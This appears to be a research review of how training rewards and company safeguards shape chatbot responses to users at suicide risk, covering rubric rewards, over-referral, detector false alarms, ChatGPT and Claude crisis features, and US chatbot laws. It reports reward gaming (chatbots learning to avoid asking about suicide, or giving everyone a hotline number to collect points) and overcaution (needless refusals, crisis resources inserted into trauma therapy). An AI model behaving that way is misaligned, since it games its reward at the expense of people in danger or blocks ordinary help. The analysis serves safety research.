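It would transfer badly to suicide risk. Strong emotion is an unreliable trigger, since someone can be calm and in great danger. The penalty might also discourage the chatbot from naming the danger. "I'm worried about you" is a serious reply to a despairing message, so a sentiment model could well score the two as emotionally similar and trigger the penalty, while a cheerful change of subject would escape it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that validating feelings is standard practice in a crisis. The useful part of their idea is that a chatbot's priorities should change with the user's state.

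### Rubrics that change during the conversation

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, develops that idea into a working reward called CARE. Before each reply, one model reads the conversation and writes a rubric with three weighted categories: understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings, and helping them move forward. Another model scores the reply against the criteria in each category. The reward is the weighted average:

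reward = *w*₁ × understanding + *w*₂ × feelings + *w*₃ × moving forward

The three weights, for feelings, understanding and moving forward, add up to 1. For a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, the rubric gave feelings the highest weight, 0.45. For a user with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, it gave moving forward a weight of 0.45. On average, feelings had the highest weight early in the conversation, until understanding overtook them around the eighth turn.

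The researchers trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, then used its scores to replace the rewards in RLVER and MICA. On a test of emotional support with simulated users, the RLVER version rose from 46.5 to 91.4 out of 100. With equal weights throughout, the score was only 64.2, so adapting the weights seems to matter. People with a background in psychology chose the CARE version's replies 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent each for ordinary RLVER and MICA.

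CARE removes RLVER's direct incentive against asking about suicide because it scores the reply, not the user's mood. But none of its three categories concerns safety. The rubric writer could include a question about suicide under "understanding", but nothing requires it to, and the researchers didn't test whether it does. They say high-risk conversations need separate escalation policies.

Safety could be added as a fourth category, but in a weighted average, high scores in the other categories could make up for a missing crisis step. If safety has a weight of 0.2, a reply that ignores Maya's hint but is otherwise perfect scores 0.80, while one that asks about suicide and scores 0.70 in the other categories gets only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. The developer would need to raise the safety weight when a user hints at suicide, or make the crisis step a requirement.

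The rubric writer might not do that when it should. On 166 pairs of replies held out from training, its rubrics favoured the reply people had chosen in 59.4 per cent of cases and the other reply in 29.1 per cent. People comparing replies may also prefer a soothing reply to one that asks a difficult question, and a rubric trained to match their choices would then favour the soothing reply too.

### Rewarding what happens afterwards

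The reward could include what happens after the conversation, so that a chatbot gets credit for a referral that Maya follows the next morning. *MICA* combines immediate progress with gains later in the same conversation, but its reward doesn't count anything that happens after the chat ends. No developer appears to have published a test of a supportive chatbot rewarded for outcomes days later.

Developers could contact users the next day and ask how they are. Suppose Maya finishes the conversation at 0.60 after the chatbot asks about suicide, and is at 0.80 the next day because a crisis worker has helped her. If the chatbot only reassures her, she finishes at 0.70 and falls to 0.40 the next day. Users who were merely sad also finish at 0.60 if the chatbot asks about suicide and 0.70 if it only reassures them, but they are at 0.70 the next day either way.

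When the two scores are averaged, asking a sad user lowers the score by 0.05, half as much as before, and asking a high-risk user raises it by 0.15. Reassurance still scores higher on average because only 5 per cent of users are at high risk, so the chatbot goes from asking 50 per cent of the time to about 31 per cent. If only the next-day score counts, asking a sad user no longer lowers the score, and the share rises to about 60 per cent. Adding a delayed score therefore isn't always enough, and the developer may have to drop the immediate one.

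Many users won't answer. In the Koko trial, fewer than half of the participants responded to the follow-up. People who have died or are in hospital can't respond, so leaving out missing answers would remove some of the worst outcomes from the reward. But counting every missing answer as a bad outcome would penalise the chatbot when people felt better and forgot to answer.

Rewarding the chatbot directly for preventing suicide attempts would require data from an enormous number of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were followed by an attempt, and asking about suicide reduced this rate by a tenth, a trial would need roughly 1.5 million conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to withhold the question from half the users, which would be hard to justify when crisis services already treat asking as a basic duty.

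Using records of past conversations would avoid the need for a trial, but a model trained on the raw records could wrongly learn that asking about suicide causes harm. Human volunteers and well-designed chatbots tend to ask the people who seem most at risk, and those people are more likely to come to harm whether or not they are asked. To correct for this, a developer would need to compare people who were asked with people who weren't but had similar signs of risk, including signs that never appeared in the text.

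## Can a chatbot refer people too readily?

Over-referral means sending users to crisis services they don't need, or referring them instead of listening. A reward based only on whether a referral appears encourages both.

### Earning the reward with a hotline number

Suppose a developer keeps RLVER's mood reward and adds 1 point whenever the chatbot mentions a crisis line. Maya hints that everyone would manage better without her, and the chatbot writes, "I'm sorry you're struggling. Please call 988." She stops typing with a mood score of 0.50, so the chatbot earns 1.50. A chatbot that asks about suicide, hears her plan and persuades her to wake her flatmate might earn 0.60 + 1 = 1.60, only slightly more. If the reward also falls by 0.1 for each extra exchange, as PPDPP's does, and the better conversation takes five more exchanges, it earns only 1.10, less than the 1.50 for just giving the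 number.

The chatbot would also learn to give everyone the crisis number, because the extra point is available in every conversation. Awarding the point only for high-risk users may not prevent this. If 5 per cent of users who drop hints are at high risk, as before, giving the number to all of them adds an average of 0.05 to the reward. This increases the total reward unless seeing the number lowers their average mood score by more than 0.05. CoPoLLM's reward discourages this by subtracting 2.0 when the planner chooses crisis intervention for a user at no risk.

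Models have taken similar shortcuts in other safety training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. It lists needless refusals and "template collapse" (falling back on stock answers) among the main ways of gaming the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives an example from ordinary dialogue. The model declines to advise on self-harm and adds that suicide is not an acceptable way to cope, and its response is labelled "overly cautious". Neither project rewarded referral, so they show only that referral could plausibly become a similar shortcut.

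### Withdrawing as the danger grows

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested whether a chatbot pulls back as a user reveals more signs of risk. They used OLMo-2-32b, whose public training data would let other researchers look for the causes of its behaviour.

The test used seven risk factors from a large review: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, self-injury without intent to die, a psychiatric hospital stay, a depression diagnosis, hopelessness, and stressful events. Clinicians wrote statements that each introduced one factor, and the researchers put them in a different random order for each of five fictional clients. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played these clients and put each statement into their own words. After every reply, they marked whether the model had named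 the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, given a specific resource such as a hotline, and invited the user to keep discussing the concern.

Only 14 per cent of the 829 replies contained such an invitation, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent at the first message to 0.8 per cent at the seventh. The exact figures are uncertain, but the decline was statistically significant. The odds that the model named the risk rose by 62 per cent roughly every two turns.

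Nearly every reply showed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support. A reward based on those two measures would have given the model almost the maximum score even as it stopped inviting the user to talk. Specific resources appeared in 41 per cent of replies. They appeared far more often when the user disclosed self-injury, suicidal thoughts or a past attempt than when the user disclosed hopelessness.

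Because each message added one risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of greater risk from that of a longer conversation. It also covers only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and only one person marked each reply. A user can keep writing without being invited to, but someone who already feels like a burden may not.

Newer models behave differently. For Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots, in 2,550 conversations. The user then declined each referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." All the chatbots referred the user at first, nearly always in their first reply, but more than a quarter of first replies didn't ask about the user's safety. After a refusal, the chatbots diverged:

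| Chatbot | Average refusals before it stopped referring (maximum 10) | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the replies that followed a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closest to reflexive referral, since it repeated the advice and did little else. Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite fault. It stayed with the user and asked about safety, but almost always dropped the referral after one refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna kept referring users while also asking about safety and offering to stay, so referral doesn't have to replace conversation.

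The chatbots rarely tried to find out why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2.0 per cent asked what stood in the way, a question Koko's scripted bot asked routinely. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer one stopped sooner, so over-referral may be becoming a smaller problem than giving up too soon in these conversations. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Their user gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas a real person might respond to a good question.

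### What users say about automatic referrals

People who have received these referrals disagree about them, often because some can use the help and others can't. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. When one user remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. He said such advice was obvious and left him feeling infantilised. Another user avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a police visit, and she said the line had once checked her location. A third, who lives ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right.

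The professionals generally favoured referral, though one warned that giving only a phone number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Survey participants also rated examples of chatbots refusing to engage, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. If referrals follow the same pattern, a mood score taken at the end of the chat would undervalue them. However, the examples covered refusals in general, and many came from online complaints.

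Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults about a time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 20 per cent sought professional care, 18 per cent talked to a friend or relative, and 22 per cent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One participant went to sleep after growing frustrated that the chatbot offered little else.

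The absence of helpline calls is striking, but only four of the 53 people described active suicidal thoughts, and more than half had never tried a helpline. The Koko trial suggests that referral can still work, at least when a bot has asked people about their objections. Ajmani and colleagues recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user decide whom to contact and what to say. The contrast between matched and generic resources in EMPATH also supports this approach, although it is only illustrative.

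A referral can also interrupt useful therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, patients deliberately stay with a distressing memory while a therapist guides them. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four models play the therapist in 250 such scenarios. The judging models flagged 274 cases in which a reply inserted crisis resources where they didn't belong. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned emergency services and a crisis line to a client who was remembering a car crash. Gemini accounted for 139 of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only two, so a model can learn when crisis resources don't belong. The judges agreed only moderately about crisis resources, however. Few people who confide in a general chatbot are doing structured trauma therapy.

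### When help arrives uninvited

Some people worry about what will happen if they call the number. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41 per cent feared that using 988 would bring the police, 40 per cent feared being forced to go to hospital, and 23 per cent feared ending up in jail.

The actual risk is much smaller. At the centres in Drapeau's main analysis, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on 16,402 of nearly two million calls, or about one in 120. In 2007 data from four centres, though, the share of calls that led to any dispatch ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. CBS News points out that the figures on involuntary rescues don't show how many involved police rather than paramedics or others. The figures may also leave out callers who were pressured into agreeing. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a critical report from Trans Lifeline,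 a peer-support hotline for transgender people, counts such coerced consent as non-consensual.

Those interventions can do lasting harm. Powell, a Michigan woman, told ABC News that police officers answered her request for help with their hands on their holsters, patted her down and left her at an emergency room. She would hesitate to ask for help again. The local police said they had no record of the incident. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, a participant called Phoenix described being beaten and handcuffed by police, but also recalled two officers who "treated me like a person".

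A Trans Lifeline researcher told WFYI (2024) that doctors can use a history of involuntary hospitalisation to deny transgender people surgery or hormones. 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that an unnecessary intervention can make someone miss days of work and add to the financial strain behind their despair.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a chatbot's referral leads to an unwanted intervention. Displaying a crisis line's number doesn't send anyone to the user's home, but a system that automatically called emergency services would.

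### Why most alarms would be false

By OpenAI's estimate, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Imagine a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity, which means it flags 90 per cent of these users, and 99 per cent specificity, which means it correctly leaves 99 per cent of the others alone. Among a million users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
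|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of planning or intent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350, or 12 per cent, are at risk. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because far more people aren't at risk than are. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent. With 800 million weekly users, the original detector would wrongly flag about eight million people a week and miss 120,000 who are at risk.

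The people who set off false alarms might include novelists, students and people describing their past. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that hotline prompts interrupt plainly autobiographical conversations and make the user angrier.

Sending emergency services to everyone the detector flags would therefore mean more than seven needless visits for each correct one. The chatbot can ask about suicide first, which is far less disruptive. Suppose 80 per cent of the correctly flagged users say yes, and the chatbot misreads 5 per cent of the wrongly flagged users as saying yes. That leaves 1,080 people in danger and 499 who aren't, so about 68 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much one direct question could improve accuracy.

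If a user says no, the chatbot should keep listening and might mention where to find help later. In this example, 270 people in danger deny it, and anyone who says no still has a 2.8 per cent chance of being at risk, about 18 times the rate among all users. A clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed described asking next about a plan, the means to carry it out and past attempts, and becoming more concerned with each yes. A chatbot could similarly offer a choice of services to someone who has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and keep urgent escalation for someone who is about to act.

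### What a missed case costs

The main reply to all this is that missing a person in danger can lead to a death, whereas showing someone an unneeded hotline number usually causes only brief irritation. At 12 per cent accuracy, about seven people see the number needlessly for each person who may need it, and the possible benefit to that person outweighs the irritation to the others. But that accuracy is too low to justify sending the police to all of them.

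The studies of callers suggest that crisis services can also help. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders who valued chatbots for everyday difficulties still considered professional human help essential in an acute crisis.

Current models already lean towards caution when they have all the facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots 112 invented cases, each in a single detailed message, and asked how soon the person needed care. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5 per cent of the emergencies, always by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Of their 786 errors, 763 were recommendations that were too urgent. Many of these were for borderline cases on which clinicians also disagreed, so some of them were reasonable.

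But repeated irritation can matter more. Someone who gets a hotline number after every sad remark may stop making such remarks, and could then fail to disclose something serious. No study here measures how often this happens. It is sensible for a chatbot to refer people readily but not automatically, and to continue the conversation either way.

### What the reward would have to measure

A developer can first test whether the chatbot responds differently to users at high and low risk. The developer runs matched conversations in which simulated users from both groups say similar things, then subtracts the low-risk group's referral rate from the high-risk group's. A chatbot that gives everyone a hotline number scores zero. CoPoLLM's planner scores about 78 percentage points, though it had the risk level in its input. A missed referral should carry more weight than a needless one because it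 is the worse error. Asking about suicide should earn separate credit, because an ambiguous hint justifies the question in both groups.

The reward also has to depend on the quality of the referral. The service should operate where the user lives, be open when the chatbot suggests it, and suit the danger, since an appointment next week won't help Maya tonight. Some simulated users should decline the first suggestion for a realistic reason, such as fear of the police, and the chatbot should earn credit for responding to that reason but no further credit for repeating the number.

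It is harder to measure whether the chatbot stays engaged with the user. A checker that looks for an invitation to continue would reward a chatbot for ending every message with "I'm here if you want to talk." Most of the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' test already made such offers after nearly every refusal. A better check is whether the next reply responds to what the user just said. Rewarding long conversations would be a mistake, because it would encourage the chatbot to become a substitute for other people.

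The developer could instead measure whether the user gets closer to human help, for example by naming someone to tell or working out what to say. Simulated users may agree to such steps too easily, so the developer would need to check high training scores against what real users do afterwards.

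## What can safeguards outside the reward do?

A company can also add safeguards that work whatever the reward taught the model. Most of them begin with a classifier that reads the conversation alongside the chatbot. The classifier earns nothing when the user cheers up, so a distress-reduction reward can't teach it to ignore danger. When it detects a possible crisis, it can trigger several responses:

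| Response | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis panel | The screen shows a hotline or other service | The user making contact |
| Routing | A different model writes the next reply | That model handling the crisis well |
| Alert | The company notifies a parent or a chosen contact | Someone having set this up beforehand |
| Human review | Trained staff look at the case | Staff reaching it in time |

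A panel only refers the user, while the other three escalate the case.

### ChatGPT's safeguards

In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The post describes wider access to hotlines, routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, and a retrained version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It also gives the estimate, used earlier, that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

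The new model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the August version. Failures therefore fell from 23 to 9 per cent, or by about three fifths, which is close to the 65 per cent fall OpenAI estimated in real conversations. Clinicians also judged that the new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.

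The three results are consistent, but they mostly measure retraining. The test scores the model's own replies, so it doesn't measure how much the panels or the routing helped. OpenAI also defined "desired behaviour" itself, and clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't break the score down by crisis step, so the 91 per cent could include replies that refer the user without asking about suicide.

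In May 2026, OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Suppose Maya tells ChatGPT about her plan on Monday, then opens a new chat on Thursday to ask how to find a new home for her cat. Her request looks routine unless ChatGPT knows about Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

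OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations, and by 39 per cent across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, but it doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 39 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 56 per cent, which would leave 44 per cent of responses failing, or from 70 to 97 per cent, which would leave 3 per cent. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could leave out a plan that the user had disclosed, or record one that didn't exist.

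A week earlier, OpenAI had made the most important addition for someone like Sophie Rottenberg, whose chatbot recommended help but alerted nobody. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software then detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. Parents with a linked teenage account could already receive similar alerts.

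Trusted Contact can bring in another person even if the user never calls anyone. But the user must set it up in advance. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone, as Rottenberg did, might never enrol, or might remove the contact when the warning appears. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which is quick for a human check but slow when an impulse can change within minutes, as NHS England notes.

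Human review is also hard to provide on this scale. Suppose 1 per cent of 800 million weekly users enrolled, and OpenAI's classifier were as accurate as the imaginary detector described earlier. It would flag about 90,000 users a week, and reviewing each for five minutes would take roughly 190 full-time staff. A small team could keep up only if few people enrolled or if the classifier passed on only the clearest cases. Passing on only the clearest cases would miss more people who, like Maya, begin with a hint.

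### How other companies respond

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude triggers a crisis banner, and the company would rather show it unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. The banner lists helplines in the user's region, chosen with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services. It can also offer a free safety-planning tool from Koko, the organisation behind the referral trial described earlier. The tool takes about five minutes, and Koko doesn't see the conversation with Claude.

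According to a protocol published by Anthropic, the system also looks for people who are worried about someone else and for fiction centred on suicide. The system runs in Anthropic's consumer application, so a company that builds a support app on Claude would presumably need its own detector. The protocol mentions internal procedures for handling concerns reported by users or others, but no automatic alert to a contact.

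After the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. Maya could see it after her first hint and then disclose a plan twenty minutes later without seeing it again. Claude could still refer her in its reply, but in the test by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user declined once. If Claude behaved the same way in the consumer application, such a user might see no further referral for most of those two hours.

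That may be too pessimistic about the application. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without a company's usual instructions or safety features. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude as a product and found that it let users call or text 988 from the platform. It also reported that Claude "holds firm" when users push back or try to change the subject. The product's safeguards could explain the difference, but the two tests also used different conversations at different times.

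Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has compared the companies' public policies. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, describe how they stood in February 2026:

| Company | Main approach to suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Validates feelings, suggests calming exercises and directs users to professional care |
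| Anthropic | Trains Claude to avoid agreeing with hopeless thoughts, and shows a crisis banner |
| Google | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt appears high-risk |
| Meta | Supplies a safety classifier that outside developers can choose to use |
| xAI | Bans the promotion of self-harm and shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | Had no public policy on the subject |

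Companies with crisis policies broadly agree on offering a hotline, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should then help the user through the crisis or step back. Google's approach reduces the risk of a harmful reply, but it also prevents the chatbot from asking what has happened. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending the conversation and displaying a number isn't necessarily adequate support, and that "call 988" isn't a safety plan.

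They found no company that connected people at risk of self-harm directly to human support. Trusted Contact has since narrowed that gap, although its reviewers notify a friend or relative rather than a crisis worker. In October 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the company was exploring easier ways to reach mental health experts, an emergency contact or a hotline, perhaps by pressing a button. A direct connection would come closer to a counsellor's warm hand-off.

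In June 2026, Partnership on AI followed up with *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a review that sorts companies' responses into six types of intervention. These range from hotline referrals to grounding, which directs a person's attention to what they can see, hear or touch. The review also identifies two problems that better detection wouldn't solve. Some users prefer the chatbot to a human, and companies face legal requirements that may conflict or lack supporting evidence.

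Both documents focus on general assistants. The new laws mainly target companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which referred far fewer simulated users to help in Liao and colleagues' tests.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts some video-game characters, voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

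A general assistant could fall within this definition. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may affect chatbots that weren't built purely for social interaction. Anthropic's protocol closely follows the statute's wording, including a warning that the service may not suit some minors, which suggests the company has prepared for the law to apply to Claude.

California law bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish the protocol's details online. People harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

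Of the three crisis steps, the law requires only referral. Operators don't have to make the chatbot ask about suicide or say that the person may be in danger. One provision could even discourage asking. From July 2027, operators must report each year on protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Legislators may have meant replies that encourage suicide, but a cautious company could block the subject altogether to comply.

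The reports will also provide little information about quality. Operators must report how many crisis notifications they issued, but not how many people in danger they missed or whether anyone contacted a crisis service. A higher total could mean better detection, more users in crisis or more unnecessary notifications.

California went further for minors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, named after Adam Raine, that OpenAI supported. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. The law therefore requires escalation as well as referral, although an alert may help less when the teenager's despair is about their parents.

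New York has had a companion-chatbot law since 2025. It requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI, according to *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), an update from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState. The reminder applies to users of all ages, whereas SB 243 requires it only for minors. These laws generally cover systems designed to simulate an ongoing human-like relationship, and most exempt products with another main purpose. Some also cover only chatbots that ask unprompted personal or emotional questions, so an assistant that only responds to what users raise may be exempt.

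Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState reports that all the companion-chatbot laws require reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The laws in Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and those in Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats to other people.

The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's may be more useful for crisis support because, as the news site AlgeriaTech reports, it requires operators to disclose each year how clinical practice guides their chatbots when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Most of the legal duties concern the first referral, which every chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' test made even without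 added safeguards. The chatbots differed much more after the user changed the subject, when Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to the referral in 99.3 per cent of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3 per cent.

None of these laws directly regulates training rewards. A mid-2025 analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and efforts to increase engagement. But those were rewards for users, like a game's surprise prizes, and the final law leaves out the restriction on them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. A developer might have to change a training reward to comply, but the rule concerns the chatbot's behaviour.

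Tennessee came closest to regulating training. A bill there would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or, as introduced, to provide emotional support through open-ended conversations. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) explains that legislators replaced the ban with a request that TACIR, a state commission, study the subject. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. The ban on encouraging suicide probably wouldn't have covered a developer whose distress-reduction reward accidentally taught a chatbot not to ask about suicide, while the ban on emotional support would have covered even a chatbot that took every crisis step.

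TACIR also noted in June that Congress had passed no significant AI legislation, and that a federal executive order seeks to override most state AI rules but exempts child safety. State rules that protect suicidal adults may therefore face a stronger federal challenge than rules that protect minors.

### When the user doesn't say it

Safeguards that rely on a classifier work only when the classifier can detect the risk. *Chatbots still pose mental health risks*, a May 2026 report from Axios, describes research by the company Mpathic in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation. Crisis panels can also miss more direct signs. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app maker's website, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of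 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. That sample is too small to estimate a general failure rate, but the result is a reason to test the panel separately from the model.

The reward can also weaken a classifier without changing it, because what the chatbot asks affects what the user discloses. Suppose 100 users at high risk drop a hint like Maya's. The classifier flags 30 per cent of those who only hint and 90 per cent of those who say plainly that they are suicidal. If the chatbot asks whether they are suicidal, 80 per cent say yes. The classifier then flags 78 users if the chatbot always asks (72 of the 80 who say yes and 6 of the other 20), but only 30 if it never asks.

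In the earlier worked example, a distress-reduction reward cut the rate of asking from 50 to 12 per cent. Here, that would cut the number of flagged users from 54 to about 36, even with a classifier as good as before. These rates are invented, but a company that tests its classifier only on conversations with the old model could miss such a drop.

A hotline panel can't make up for the missing question, because it doesn't reveal whether Maya has a plan or why she won't call. A classifier can do more if it changes who writes the next reply or what instructions the model receives. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a label describing the danger wasn't enough, but adding a clinical protocol greatly improved the replies. A company could similarly instruct the model to ask about suicide when there is a weak warning sign, and reserve panels and alerts for clearer danger.

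The app could also use a script like Koko's to ask the question, instead of relying on a trained model to choose the moment. An emotional-support app could ask every new user a few screening questions and repeat them from time to time, which would reach some people who never hint that they need help. A reward for reducing distress couldn't train the app to skip these questions. Some people would still answer no out of shame or fear, and a form can't follow up as gently as a counsellor.
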